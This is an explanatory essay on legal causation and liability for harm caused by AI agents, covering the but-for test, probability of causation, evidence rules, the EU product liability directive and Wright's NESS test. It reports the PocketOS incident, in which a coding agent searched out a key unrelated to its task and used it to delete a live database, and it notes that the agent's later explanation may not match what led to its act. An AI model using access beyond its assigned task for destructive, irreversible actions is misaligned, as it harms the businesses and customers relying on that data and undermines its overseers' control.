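# Causal responsibility for harm done by AI systems: but-for tests, proximate and distal causes, and accountability for unmonitored deployment

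## The questions and the people involved

Causal responsibility is the link between what someone did, or failed to do, and a resulting harm. Lawyers use the idea to decide who pays compensation, and philosophers use it to decide whom it is fair to blame. Both developed it from cases in which a person or an ordinary machine did the damage. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue an objective by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages, do not fit those cases well. The person who set the objective may never have thought of the harmful step, the company that built the agent has usually never heard of the victim, and the agent itself owns nothing and cannot appear in court.

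### One deletion and five contributors

In an invented case, a small firm sells booking software to hotels and rents storage from a cloud provider. One Friday the firm's owner tells an AI agent to cut the cloud bill. The owner gives the agent a key, a string of characters that lets it act on the firm's cloud account and delete any of the firm's storage. The owner then switches off the setting that makes the agent wait for approval, and goes home. The agent deletes a hotel's records, which lowers the bill but costs the hotel $100,000.

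Earlier, the agent's developer had decided to skip the tests for destructive actions, and the cloud provider had decided to issue the key without limits on its use.

| Contributor | Role | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Deployer and user | Set the objective, handed over the key, switched off approvals, left |
| Developer | Built the agent | Skipped tests for destructive actions |
| Cloud provider | Supplied the storage | Issued a key without limits |
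| AI agent | Carried out the task | Picked deletion as the means and ran the command |
| Hotel | Suffered the loss | Relied on the firm's copy of its records |

The owner here is both deployer and user. A deployer puts an AI system to work and decides what it can access and how it is supervised, while a user gives it instructions. In a larger firm, the IT department might issue the key and a junior employee might type the request. "Developer" also covers several roles. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, distinguishes between collecting data, training a model, designing a product around it, training it further for a particular use, testing it, releasing it and monitoring it afterwards. A different company, in a different country, may handle each stage.

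The table includes the hotel because it contributed to the loss, which does not by itself mean it was at fault. If the hotel had kept its own copy of the records, it would have lost an afternoon instead of $100,000.

### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates a similar case to Friday 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use to run reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day by the company's founder, Crane, describes a coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, at work on a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's system. When the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, it searched for a key, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud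 provider. The volume held the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups in the same volume seemed to have been lost too. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts that the key was valid and that Railway's API ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

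The two accounts differ on the key, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web addresses. Crane wrote that every Railway key carried full powers and that PocketOS had no warning of this. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer narrower keys and PocketOS's had the broadest scope available, though he conceded that the process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. Crane's post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, also treated three months of data as lost, but they were not. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface as well.

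Both sides had an interest in how the incident was explained. Crane, who had already contacted lawyers, called it a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design. That list omits PocketOS, which had left the key in a file that the agent could read. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" that held a key with full permissions, which suggests that the customer was at fault. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as both the deployer and a harmed party.

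The invented owner is easier to blame than Crane, because the owner gave the agent the key and turned approvals off, whereas PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules and had not meant it to have the key. Nothing else in the example is unusual, and there are other cases like PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season from a production server. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

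### How much the human delegates

Abdelwahab's post points out that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Someone gave it a task, and the agent chose deletion as a way to finish it. An objective is what the system is told to achieve, and the means are the steps it takes to get there. Delegation has three levels, depending on who decides the objective and who decides the means.

At the lowest level, the human sets both. The owner names four storage volumes and tells the agent to delete them, and it does. If one of the four holds the hotel's records, the error is the owner's, since a simple script could have done nearly everything the agent did.

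At the next level up, the human sets the objective and the system chooses how to meet it. "Cut the cloud bill" is one such instruction. In the Law Commission's example, a person asks an agent to plan and book a holiday, and the agent chooses a destination, searches for rooms, and buys the flights through a web browser. The traveller knows roughly what to expect but has not approved any of the steps.

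At the highest level, the system picks both the problem and the solution. The owner tells the agent to look after the firm, and the agent decides to tackle the cloud bill through deletion. Leib mentions a shop in San Francisco that comes close. Andon Labs, which tests how far AI can run organisations, gave its agent, "Luna", complete control over the shop's hiring, stock and design. Even so, people at Andon Labs decided that there should be a shop. Every such arrangement starts with some human instruction, but these instructions vary in how much they leave the agent to decide.

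The levels are not sharply separated, for the same reason. At PocketOS, fixing the credential mismatch was a means of finishing the assigned task, but then became an objective in its own right, with deletion as the means. The case is at the middle level if we consider only the assigned task, and higher if we consider the fix, which nobody had requested.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms in English law. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that, on the statement's analysis, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode. The statement does not bind any court, but judges and lawyers will probably use it as a starting point. Psychologists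 have also varied the level of delegation in experiments to see how people assign blame.

### Four questions in one

The question "Who is responsible for the hotel's loss?" combines at least four questions, and each has a different answer in the example.

Who caused the harm is a factual question, and at first sight all five contributors did. The agent is as much a cause as the others, since its command removed the records, and the hotel is a cause too. Calling them causes implies nothing about whether they deserve praise or blame.

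Moral blame depends on what each party knew, what they could control and how much care they took. The owner is the most to blame, because they handed over a dangerous key and then removed the one check that might have caught a mistake. The developer and the provider each took a shortcut that someone in their business should have questioned. The hotel is not to blame, because trusting a supplier with your records is not wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent can be blamed at all, and the fact that it was a cause of the harm does not settle the question.

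Liability determines who must pay, and that may not be the person to blame. If the firm is a company, the hotel can normally claim against the company but not against the owner's own savings. An insurer may have to pay although it had no part in the events. The firm's contract with the hotel may cap compensation far below $100,000. Some rules impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, so a blameless person can have to pay. Sometimes nobody pays, as in the Law Commission's example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons no one can establish, after its makers had tested it rigorously and met every applicable standard. If the makers took all reasonable precautions, they were not careless, and a claim that depends on carelessness fails even though their product caused the injury.

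Finally, someone must answer for what happened by explaining it to the people it hurt, producing the records, and helping to put things right. This duty can arise before anyone has answered the other three questions, and it can fall on people who deny all fault. Crane blamed two other companies for the PocketOS deletion but still spent the Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. In the hotel's case, the cloud provider may owe no compensation but be the only party with logs showing when the deletion ran and which key authorised it.

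An AI agent is a poor candidate for this last role because it cannot make amends and may not explain its actions accurately. Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply, a list of the rules it had broken, as a confession. The reply is weak evidence, because a language model asked such a question will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the act. The server logs are better evidence.

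### Why nobody sues the agent

No legal system treats an AI system as a person whom a victim can sue for compensation. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on their status. Objects hold no rights and owe no duties, so responsibility for what they do must fall on a person or a company. Similarly, a dog can cause an injury and, in its way, choose to, but the victim claims against the owner. Alexander and colleagues read the litigation over self-driving systems, such as *Benavides v. Tesla* in Florida, as placing blame on drivers, manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not on the car.

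The apparent exceptions don't amount to much. American cases with names like *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) look like lawsuits against things, but they let a court decide who gets property when its owner is absent or unknown, without holding the property responsible. Saudi Arabia granted "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia in 2017, but the Law Commission notes that some commentators attribute this to publicity.

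In England, the Law Commission wrote in 2025 that AI systems can be neither sued nor prosecuted. The Taskforce's statement of July 2026 starts from the same premise, and the law firm Freshfields explains that responsibility therefore has to be divided among the people and companies around the system. The Taskforce concluded that existing law can mostly do this without a special regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting the treatment of AI tools as people. Brinsa (2026) reports the remark in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* and notes that no rule, statute or court decision supports it. Some scholars propose giving certain AI systems legal personality in the future.

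### What the hotel would have to prove

The hotel therefore has to find a human being or a company to sue. Against the booking firm it has a contract and would probably rely on that first. It has no contract with the developer or the cloud provider, and there the usual route is negligence, the part of the law that compensates people for harm done by carelessness. American teaching materials such as *Torts notes* and the torts textbook on Open Casebook divide a negligence claim into five elements:

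1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. Factual cause: the breach in fact contributed to the harm.
4. Proximate cause: the link between the breach and the harm is close enough for the law to attach liability to it.
5. Damage: the claimant suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates.

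The hotel must establish all of them against each defendant separately, so it could win against one and lose against another on the same facts. Duty is easy to show against a firm that had agreed to look after the records. It is harder to show against a developer that had no dealings with the hotel, and the Law Commission considers the duties of companies in an AI supply chain currently unclear. The House of Lords faced a similar obstacle in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, and held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a consumer with whom it had no contract. Damage may also be difficult to establish, because courts in England and much of the United States are reluctant to compensate a stranger for purely financial losses. The hotel has lost data and money, but nobody was injured and no building burnt down.

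Breach and factual cause are easily confused. The developer was careless and its agent deleted the records, but the deletion must also have happened because of the carelessness. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* gives the usual requirement that the claimant would not have suffered the harm if the defendant had done what a reasonable person would have done. For the developer, factual cause therefore depends on whether the tests it skipped would have changed what the agent did that Friday.

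## The but-for test and how it is proved

Courts usually decide factual cause with the but-for test: an event is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers have criticised the test for decades, as Wagner notes in *Causal AI* (2024), but courts have kept it. To apply it, a court imagines that something else had happened in place of the conduct in question and works out whether the harm would still have followed. Lawyers call this imagined version of events the counterfactual. Even very careless conduct was not a cause of the hotel's loss if the hotel would have lost its records anyway.

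### What would have happened instead

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what alternative to compare the conduct with. If the owner's decision to switch off approvals is compared with having no AI agent that Friday, the bill stays high, the records survive, and the owner caused the loss. If it is compared with running the same agent with approvals switched on, the answer depends on how the owner would have replied to a request. If the agent would have asked to delete four storage volumes that nobody had opened for 90 days, and the owner would have said yes, then switching off approvals made no difference.

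Negligence law narrows the choice of comparison, because the court changes only the careless part of the defendant's conduct, replacing it with reasonable care. Using an AI agent to cut a bill is not careless in itself, so the fair comparison is the same agent with approvals on. The hotel still has some influence over the comparison, since it decides which carelessness to allege. If its lawyers argue that the owner should never have given an agent access to live data, they can easily show factual cause, but they will struggle to prove that a reasonable firm would have refused to use one. If they argue only that the owner should have left approvals on, they can easily prove carelessness, but will find it hard to show that it caused the harm.

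The same choice arises for every contributor.

| Conduct removed | What replaces it | What happens to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Owner used an agent | Owner cuts the bill by hand | Safe, unless the owner makes the same mistake |
| Owner switched off approvals | Agent asks before deleting | Safe if the owner would have refused |
| Owner handed over a key to everything | Key that cannot delete | Safe, unless the agent finds another key |
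| Developer skipped the tests | Developer tests before release | Safe if the tests would have led to a fix that worked |
| Provider issued a key without limits | Provider offers a narrower key as an option | Safe if the owner would have picked it |
| Provider issued a key without limits | Provider issues a narrow key unless asked for more | Safe, unless the owner would have asked for more |
| Agent ran the deletion | Agent finds another saving | Safe |
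| Hotel chose this firm | Hotel uses another supplier | Safe, barring a similar accident there |

The PocketOS case shows why the distinction between the provider's two rows matters. Railway says it offered narrower keys, but PocketOS still ended up with the broadest one. A customer who overlooks an option when it is available would probably overlook it in the counterfactual too. A provider that merely failed to offer a narrower key may therefore not be a but-for cause of the harm, while one that could have made the narrower key the default may be. The case also shows why the third row has a condition, because the Cursor agent had no deletion key for its task but searched for one and found it.

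In the case of the developer, the records survive only if the tests expose the tendency to delete live data, the developer acts on the result, and the fix holds on the firm's account that Friday. Suppose each step is 80% likely once the one before it has happened. The chance of all three is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, just above the 50% threshold in a civil court. At 75% each, the chance falls to 42% and the hotel loses, even though each step was probable on its own. Long chains of this kind therefore favour defendants whose part came early in the sequence of events.

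### Too many causes

The last row of the table is correct, but it would not help a defendant much. If the hotel had signed with another supplier, the agent would have had nothing of the hotel's to delete. The hotel's choice was therefore a but-for cause of the loss, just as much as the owner's decision to switch off approvals. The advice of whoever recommended the firm and the invention of cloud storage were also but-for causes. Omissions count too, including that of anyone who could have phoned the owner with a warning that evening and did not.

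The but-for test does not rank these causes, and courts shorten the list by other means. They exclude the hotel's choice because picking an ordinary supplier is not careless. They exclude the inventor of cloud storage for the same reason, and the invention would also be too remote from the harm. Wagner separates remoteness, or proximate cause, entirely from factual cause. He treats it as a normative question about how much of the harm falls within the risk that made the conduct careless.

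The but-for test is more useful for clearing people than for identifying who is responsible. If the developer had also carelessly left a mistake in a manual that the owner never opened, the hotel could not claim for it, because the mistake made no difference to the harm. The test sometimes clears too many people, because when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm, neither passes. Courts need a different rule for those cases.

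### The Taskforce's statement

Few courts have yet had to apply any of this to an AI system. English lawyers therefore lean on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of 7 July 2026, which six barristers drafted and which covers harm that nobody set out to cause. The drafters defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is hard to see, and its user has limited control. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported them, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement is neither legal advice nor a proposal for reform. It does not bind judges, but they have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

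Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the Taskforce saw the but-for test as workable in many cases and thought that the system's autonomy would often have no bearing on what caused the loss. The Taskforce accepted that opacity can make a counterfactual hard to establish, but called the difficulties "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Its view deserves somewhat less weight because its job includes promoting the use of English law for new technology, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) sets out, so it was unlikely to say that English law could not cope.

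Bathaee had taken the opposite view of American law in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, where he named intent and causation as the doctrines most at risk from machine learning, because lawyers built them around human conduct. On factual cause, the Taskforce has the stronger argument. A court applying the but-for test needs to know whether the agent would have deleted the records in other circumstances, and it can learn that without knowing why the agent deleted them. To find out what the model does when approvals are on, someone has to run it that way rather than examine its internal workings, and the result may differ each time.

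### A system that behaves differently on each run

Ordinary software normally does the same thing again when given the same input in the same state, so an engineer can change one setting and see what difference it makes. An AI agent built on a language model is harder to test this way, because the model writes its output piece by piece and usually picks each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. One different word early on can change what the agent does next. If the Friday instruction were repeated, the agent might delete something, choose a cheaper storage plan or ask a question.

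Repeated runs then produce a rate. Suppose an expert copies the firm's account and gives the agent the owner's instruction 100 times, and the agent deletes live records in 10 runs. The expert then repeats the runs with the version a careful developer would have released after proper tests, and it deletes live records in 6. A civil court in England or the United States asks whether it is more likely than not that the deletion on the actual Friday would not have happened without the developer's fault.

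Call the risk with the fault *p₁* and the risk without it *p₀*. Here *p₁* is 10% and *p₀* is 6%. If the fault only ever adds deletions, then of every ten harmful runs with the fault, six would have gone wrong anyway and four happened because of it. All that anyone knows about the real Friday is that it was a harmful run with the fault present. The chance that it was one of the four is:

(*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁* = (10 − 6) / 10 = 40%

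Dividing both terms by *p₁* turns the left-hand side into 1 − *p₀*/*p₁*. The relative risk, RR, is the ratio *p₁*/*p₀*, so:

Probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

With deletions in 10 and 6 runs out of 100, RR is 1.67 and the formula gives 40%, so the hotel loses. If the careful version deletes records in only 3 runs out of 100, RR is 3.33, the formula gives 70%, and the hotel wins. The formula gives exactly 50% when RR is 2, so to win on figures alone, the hotel has to show that the fault more than doubled the risk.

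A developer can pay for fewer losses than its fault caused, or for more. Suppose 100 firms use the same agent and ten of them lose records. With the first set of figures, the developer's fault caused four of the losses, but the developer pays for none. With the second set, its fault caused seven, and the developer pays for all ten.

### When the formula holds

The expert's copy has to match the real Friday, with the same model version, instruction, key and files. Developers withdraw old models, so a hotel that sues two years later may find that nobody can run the one that did the damage. The comparison version is a worse problem because it may never have existed. The developer did not run the tests or make the fix, so somebody has to build the agent it should have released, and the two sides' experts will build different ones. The copy and the comparison version must also differ only in the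 fault. If the careful version uses a newer model, part of any improvement comes from the newer model.

The formula also depends on the fault never preventing a deletion, which is doubtful for AI agents because retraining a model to fix one habit can change others. Suppose the careful version avoids six of the ten original deletions but makes two new ones, because it has become more confident about files that look like duplicates. It deletes records in six runs out of 100, including four of the original ten, so the expert's totals are the same as before. But the fault caused six of the ten original deletions, so the probability of causation is 60%.

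The same totals can therefore fit cases on either side of the line. With 10 and 6, the true figure could be anything from 40% to 100%, since at most six of the ten harmful runs could have gone wrong anyway. Counting more runs does not help, because nobody can put the same Friday through both versions and see which deletions match. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the Taskforce concedes a counterfactual may sometimes be conceptually impossible to determine, and this is a fair example. The hotel bears the burden of proof, so the uncertainty counts against it.

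The formula is for a claimant who knows only that a harmful run took place. Evidence about the particular run can override the average. If the agent's log shows that it checked whether the volume was in live use, misread a label and went ahead, and the skipped tests covered that label, the probability that testing would have prevented the deletion is much higher than 40%. If the log shows that the agent deleted the volume for a reason that no test would have covered, the probability is close to zero.

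The unit of measurement has to fit the question. If the owner gave the same instruction every Friday for a year, the chance of at least one deletion would be about 99.6% at a weekly risk of 10% and about 96% at a weekly risk of 6%. With those yearly figures, the formula gives a probability of causation of only about 4%, because almost every firm would have lost something within the year at either rate. The single run is the right unit for deciding who caused this Friday's loss. The yearly figures are relevant, if at all, to how much the records were worth, given that the hotel was likely to lose them soon.

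A hundred runs of each version are also too few to estimate the probability of causation precisely. With 10 deletions against 3, the conventional 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 91%. A thousand runs of each at the same rates would narrow it to between 55% and 80%. A civil court does not require 95% confidence, but a defendant's expert would stress that the interval from a hundred runs includes zero.

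The hotel is still better placed than many claimants because experts may be able to rerun an agent a thousand times in an afternoon, while nobody can rerun a worker's life without the asbestos. The Taskforce expected experts to carry out such reruns. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, which are limits on what a system may do. These experiments can show what the agent would have asked with approvals on, and how often, but not how the owner would have replied. That requires evidence about the owner, such as how many earlier requests they had turned down.

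### When the records are missing

An expert who wants to recreate the events of that Friday needs to know what information the agent had. If nobody kept the instruction, the settings or the agent's log, the hotel cannot prove much, and the people who failed to keep them may benefit from that failure.

English judges dealt with a similar unfairness in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010). Thomas Keefe had cooked in ships' galleys for more than 35 years, and a 2004 test showed that noise had damaged his hearing, according to Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle*. His employer had a duty to measure the noise on its boats but had not. Keefe had given fairly detailed evidence that the galleys were too loud, a captain said in general terms that they were not, and the trial judge found for the company. The Court of Appeal reversed this and awarded his widow £3,000 plus interest.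 Lord Justice Longmore said that when a defendant's breach has made evidence difficult or impossible to obtain, the court should judge the claimant's evidence "benevolently" and the defendant's "critically".

The Taskforce thought that courts could treat AI cases in the same way. Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives one of the Taskforce's examples, in which an application developer should have made sure that the system recorded certain inputs but did not. The rule applies only to a defendant whose own breach caused the gap in the record, so if nobody had a duty to log the agent's steps, the lack of a log does not help the hotel.

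Later decisions have limited the reach of *Keefe*. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), another claim for hearing loss, an engineer had estimated the noise in a factory from a later survey of comparable conditions. CMS Law-Now's *Court of Appeal clarifies approach to findings of fact* (2019) explains that the trial judge was entitled to rely on the estimate and did not need to draw inferences against the employer, especially as the claimant had exaggerated. For an AI agent, the obvious counterpart to such an estimate would be a set of reruns. A developer that kept no logs could commission its own simulations, show a relative risk below 2, and argue that the court has no need to draw inferences against it from the missing logs.

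The Court of Appeal was stricter still in 2025. Elaine Johnstone died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working in the office of a garage where a mechanic used compressed air to blow asbestos dust out of brakes. The garage admitted unsafe practices but had no records of air monitoring. Her husband argued that, because of this gap, the judge should have accepted his expert's estimate of the mechanic's exposure, which was nearly five times that of the garage's expert. Coulson, Davies and Zacaroli (2025) rejected this argument in *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited*. The duty to keep such records had existed for only the last 12 to 18 months of her seven and a half years there, the records would have covered the workshop and not the office, and the higher estimate did not fit the judge's findings of fact. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025)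 advises lawyers to assume that a party must still prove its case. The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in October 2025 (Weightmans, *Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal in key mesothelioma case*, 2025).

*Keefe* therefore helps a claimant who has their own evidence when the defendant disputes it but failed to keep records that could have tested it. A cook knows how loud the galley was, but the hotel did not see what the agent did. It would need other evidence for the court to read benevolently, such as an expert's reruns based on an estimate of the missing settings. The provider's server logs would help establish the time of the deletion and the key used, but not what led up to it.

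### When proof is impossible

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several negligent exposures to asbestos could each have caused a claimant's mesothelioma, and medical science could not identify which one did. Under the but-for test, every defendant could have avoided liability by arguing that another defendant's exposure might have caused the disease. The House of Lords held that a claimant need only show that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of the disease. English law has a separate rule on material contribution to the damage itself, which belongs with cases of redundant causes.

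The fault raised the risk of deletion from 6% to 10%, so the chance that it caused the deletion is 40%. The hotel therefore fails the but-for test, but it could succeed under *Fairchild*, because no court is likely to call a two-thirds increase in risk trivial. The materiality requirement still excludes some claims. In Johnstone's case, the judge put the increase in risk at 0.1% or less and held that it was not material, so her husband lost on that ground too.

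Whether the *Fairchild* exception applies to AI is uncertain. Mills & Reeve read the Taskforce as seeing no reason why it could not. The passage that Mandagere quotes is more cautious. It states that a court might treat causation differently where an AI system's opacity or autonomy makes it scientifically impossible to prove the right counterfactual. A&O Shearman note that some lawyers want the exception extended beyond personal injury, but courts have not done so, and a hotel's claim for financial loss is very different from that of a worker dying from asbestos exposure.

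The stronger objection is that proof in *Fairchild* was scientifically impossible, whereas much of the difficulty with AI agents is not scientific. Where the model, the instruction and the files all survive, an expert can measure the risks. The hotel then has a means of proving its case, and a result of 40% means that its evidence is weak. If courts accepted any increase in risk as enough, a deployer would have to pay for many deletions that would have happened anyway. The exception fits better where the model has been permanently lost through nobody's breach, or where no one can tell from the totals which deletions the fault caused. Even then, a judge would have to extend a rule that courts apply with care, as *Johnstone* shows.

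### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The EU changed the burden of proof with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Claimants have to prove a defect rather than carelessness, which means showing that the product was not as safe as people are entitled to expect. They also have to prove that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Articles 9 and 10 make these things easier to prove.

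Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must take account of trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Freshfields' *Product risks today* explains that claimants should not need experts to use the evidence, but warns of the burden on companies with very technical products. For example, a company could find it hard to present several gigabytes of an agent's logs in such a form.

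Article 10 contains the presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
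- If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties, particularly technical or scientific ones, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows that what they are trying to prove is likely.

None of this helps the hotel, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive covers the destruction of data only when the data are not used for professional purposes. It would help a private customer whose family photographs were on storage that the agent deleted. That customer might establish that an agent which deletes live files without asking is defective. Loss of files is the kind of damage one would expect from such a defect, so the court would presume the causal link. The developer could use its reruns, with 6 losses in 100 against 10, to argue that the photographs would probably have been lost anyway. These are the same figures as in the English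 case, but here the developer would have to pay for the experiment and persuade the court.

The effect of the presumption for difficult cases is harder to predict. Mondaq's *Defective By Design* says that someone injured by an AI system should not have to explain how the system works or why its characteristics make causation hard to establish. The claimant must still show that the causal link is "likely", and courts will have to decide what that means. If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in countries where judges already use that standard, but a good deal where they expect something closer to certainty. If it means less than that, a 40% probability might be enough.

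Article 9 also has a gap, because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a developer that never logged the agent's steps has no logs to disclose. Freshfields notes that the Directive does not define a failure to disclose, so a court might or might not treat missing logs as one. *Keefe* does cover a defendant who should have made a record and did not, but it leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, whereas Article 10 can shift it. Someone suing over lost files would benefit from both rules, but can generally rely on only one because the Directive is not part of English law.

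### Whether a causal model could supply the counterfactual

Wagner argues that computers will soon be able to tell causes from correlations in large datasets, and that this "causal AI" could take moments to settle disputes that now last years or decades. His proposed method is the structural causal model. A researcher lists the relevant variables, draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, and writes an equation for each effect. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the researcher changes one variable, holds the others constant and recalculates.

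A small model of the Friday might have two equations:

Deletion = the key allows it AND the agent chooses it AND (approvals are off OR the owner says yes)

Loss = deletion AND no other copy exists

If approvals are off, the key is permissive and the agent attempts the deletion, the loss occurs in the causal model. If approvals are on, the first equation depends on whether the owner says yes. The parties dispute that fact, and the model cannot supply it. The model does show where they disagree, because the hotel's lawyers and the owner's would have to assign different values to the same variable. Wagner acknowledges that causal models are limited in this way. He writes that they come from people who already know a good deal about what causes what, and that a deficient model applied to clean data will give wrong answers.

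Data from other firms might indicate how the owner would have replied, or show what approvals usually achieve. Suppose that firms that switch off approvals lose records more often than firms that keep approvals on. Careless owners probably both switch off approvals and hand out powerful keys, so the keys may cause some of the extra losses. Wagner calls a common cause, such as this carelessness, a confounder, and gives the example of warm weather, which raises both ice cream sales and crime. A researcher who has recorded the type of key can compare firms that use the same type, but a researcher without that record may never notice the problem. Wagner admits that a confounder left out of the model can distort everything in it.

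Incident reports can also mislead researchers about causes. A firm gets into a database of AI accidents because something went wrong, whether through a powerful key, missing approvals or something else. Listed firms that had approvals turned on will therefore tend to have had some other serious weakness, even if approvals and such weaknesses are unrelated among firms in general. A researcher who studied only the listed firms could conclude that approvals make keys more dangerous. Statisticians call a shared effect, such as the accident here, a collider, and Wagner warns that holding a collider constant creates correlations where no causal link exists.

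Most of this causal modelling is unnecessary for the agent's own behaviour, because an expert can run the agent with and without the fault. Causal models are valuable when experiments are impossible, unethical or too expensive, as with smoking. Here they are more useful for the human parts of the counterfactual, such as how often owners refuse a request of this kind late on a Friday.

Wagner himself expects the advances to help mainly with what he calls forward-looking causation, the probability that a type of act will lead to a type of harm. Knowing that probability would help a regulator decide whether to require approvals, or a developer decide which tests to run. The but-for test concerns a past event, in this case the deletion on Friday. Even if a better model established beyond dispute that the fault raised the risk from 6% to 10%, the hotel still couldn't tell whether its own records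 were among the four in every ten losses that the fault caused or the six that would have happened anyway.

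## When several causes would each have been enough

When each of several causes would have been enough on its own to produce a harm, nobody caused it under the but-for test. Such cases are rare in court, but they are easy to create with AI agents, because a firm may run several agents on the same account or have some check the others' work.

### Two deletions without a but-for cause

Suppose the owner hires two contractors to cut the cloud bill, and each runs its own agent on the firm's account. Agent A deletes the hotel's records at 6.00 pm. At 6.01 agent B sends a command to delete the same records, but they are already gone. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the harm before a second cause can. A's command fails the but-for test because B's would have deleted the records a minute later. B's command also fails, since the records would still have been deleted at 6.00 without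 it.

Suppose instead that a single agent asks to delete the records, and that the account collects votes from three review agents and allows the deletion if at least two approve. Each reviewer is run by a different company, and all three approve. If any one of them had refused, the other two approvals would still have been enough, so no single approval passes the but-for test. This is called overdetermination. In its simplest form, each cause would have been enough alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Here, any two of the three approvals would have been enough.

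If the harm is described more exactly, as the loss of the records at 6.00, A's command passes the but-for test. But so does a slow connection that delayed the deletion until 6.00, even though it only postponed the loss. Wright (2001) objects in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that a description detailed enough to pick out the right cause begs the question. A more exact description also wouldn't help with the approvals, because two votes would have released the deletion at the same moment as three.

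### Wright's NESS test

Wright, an American law professor, calls his test NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition was a cause of the harm if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to bring about the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an early version in 1959. They drew on David Hume and on John Stuart Mill, who had observed that several sets of conditions can each be enough on the same occasion.

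For agent A, the set contains the records' presence in the volume at 6.00, the lack of another copy, a key that allowed deletion, and A's command. All of these conditions held, and together they were enough for the loss. The other three would not have been enough without A's command, so the command was a cause. The matching set for agent B must include the records' presence at 6.01. The records were gone by then, so that set was never complete, though it would have been if A had done nothing.

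In the reviewer example, approvals 1 and 2, the request and the lack of another copy form a sufficient set. Without approval 1, that set has only one approval, which is too few, so approval 1 was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two approvals. Wright uses it to explain *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), in which 26 mill owners fouled a creek in New York. Each owner's discharge was trivial, and removing any one of them would not have prevented the stench, yet the court held that all of the owners had caused it. If it took *N* discharges to ruin the claimant's land, each was a necessary member of a set with *N* − 1 others.

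A but-for cause must be necessary given everything else that was present, while a NESS cause need only be necessary within one sufficient set, regardless of what other sets exist. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) notes that Wright calls these strong and weak necessity, respectively.

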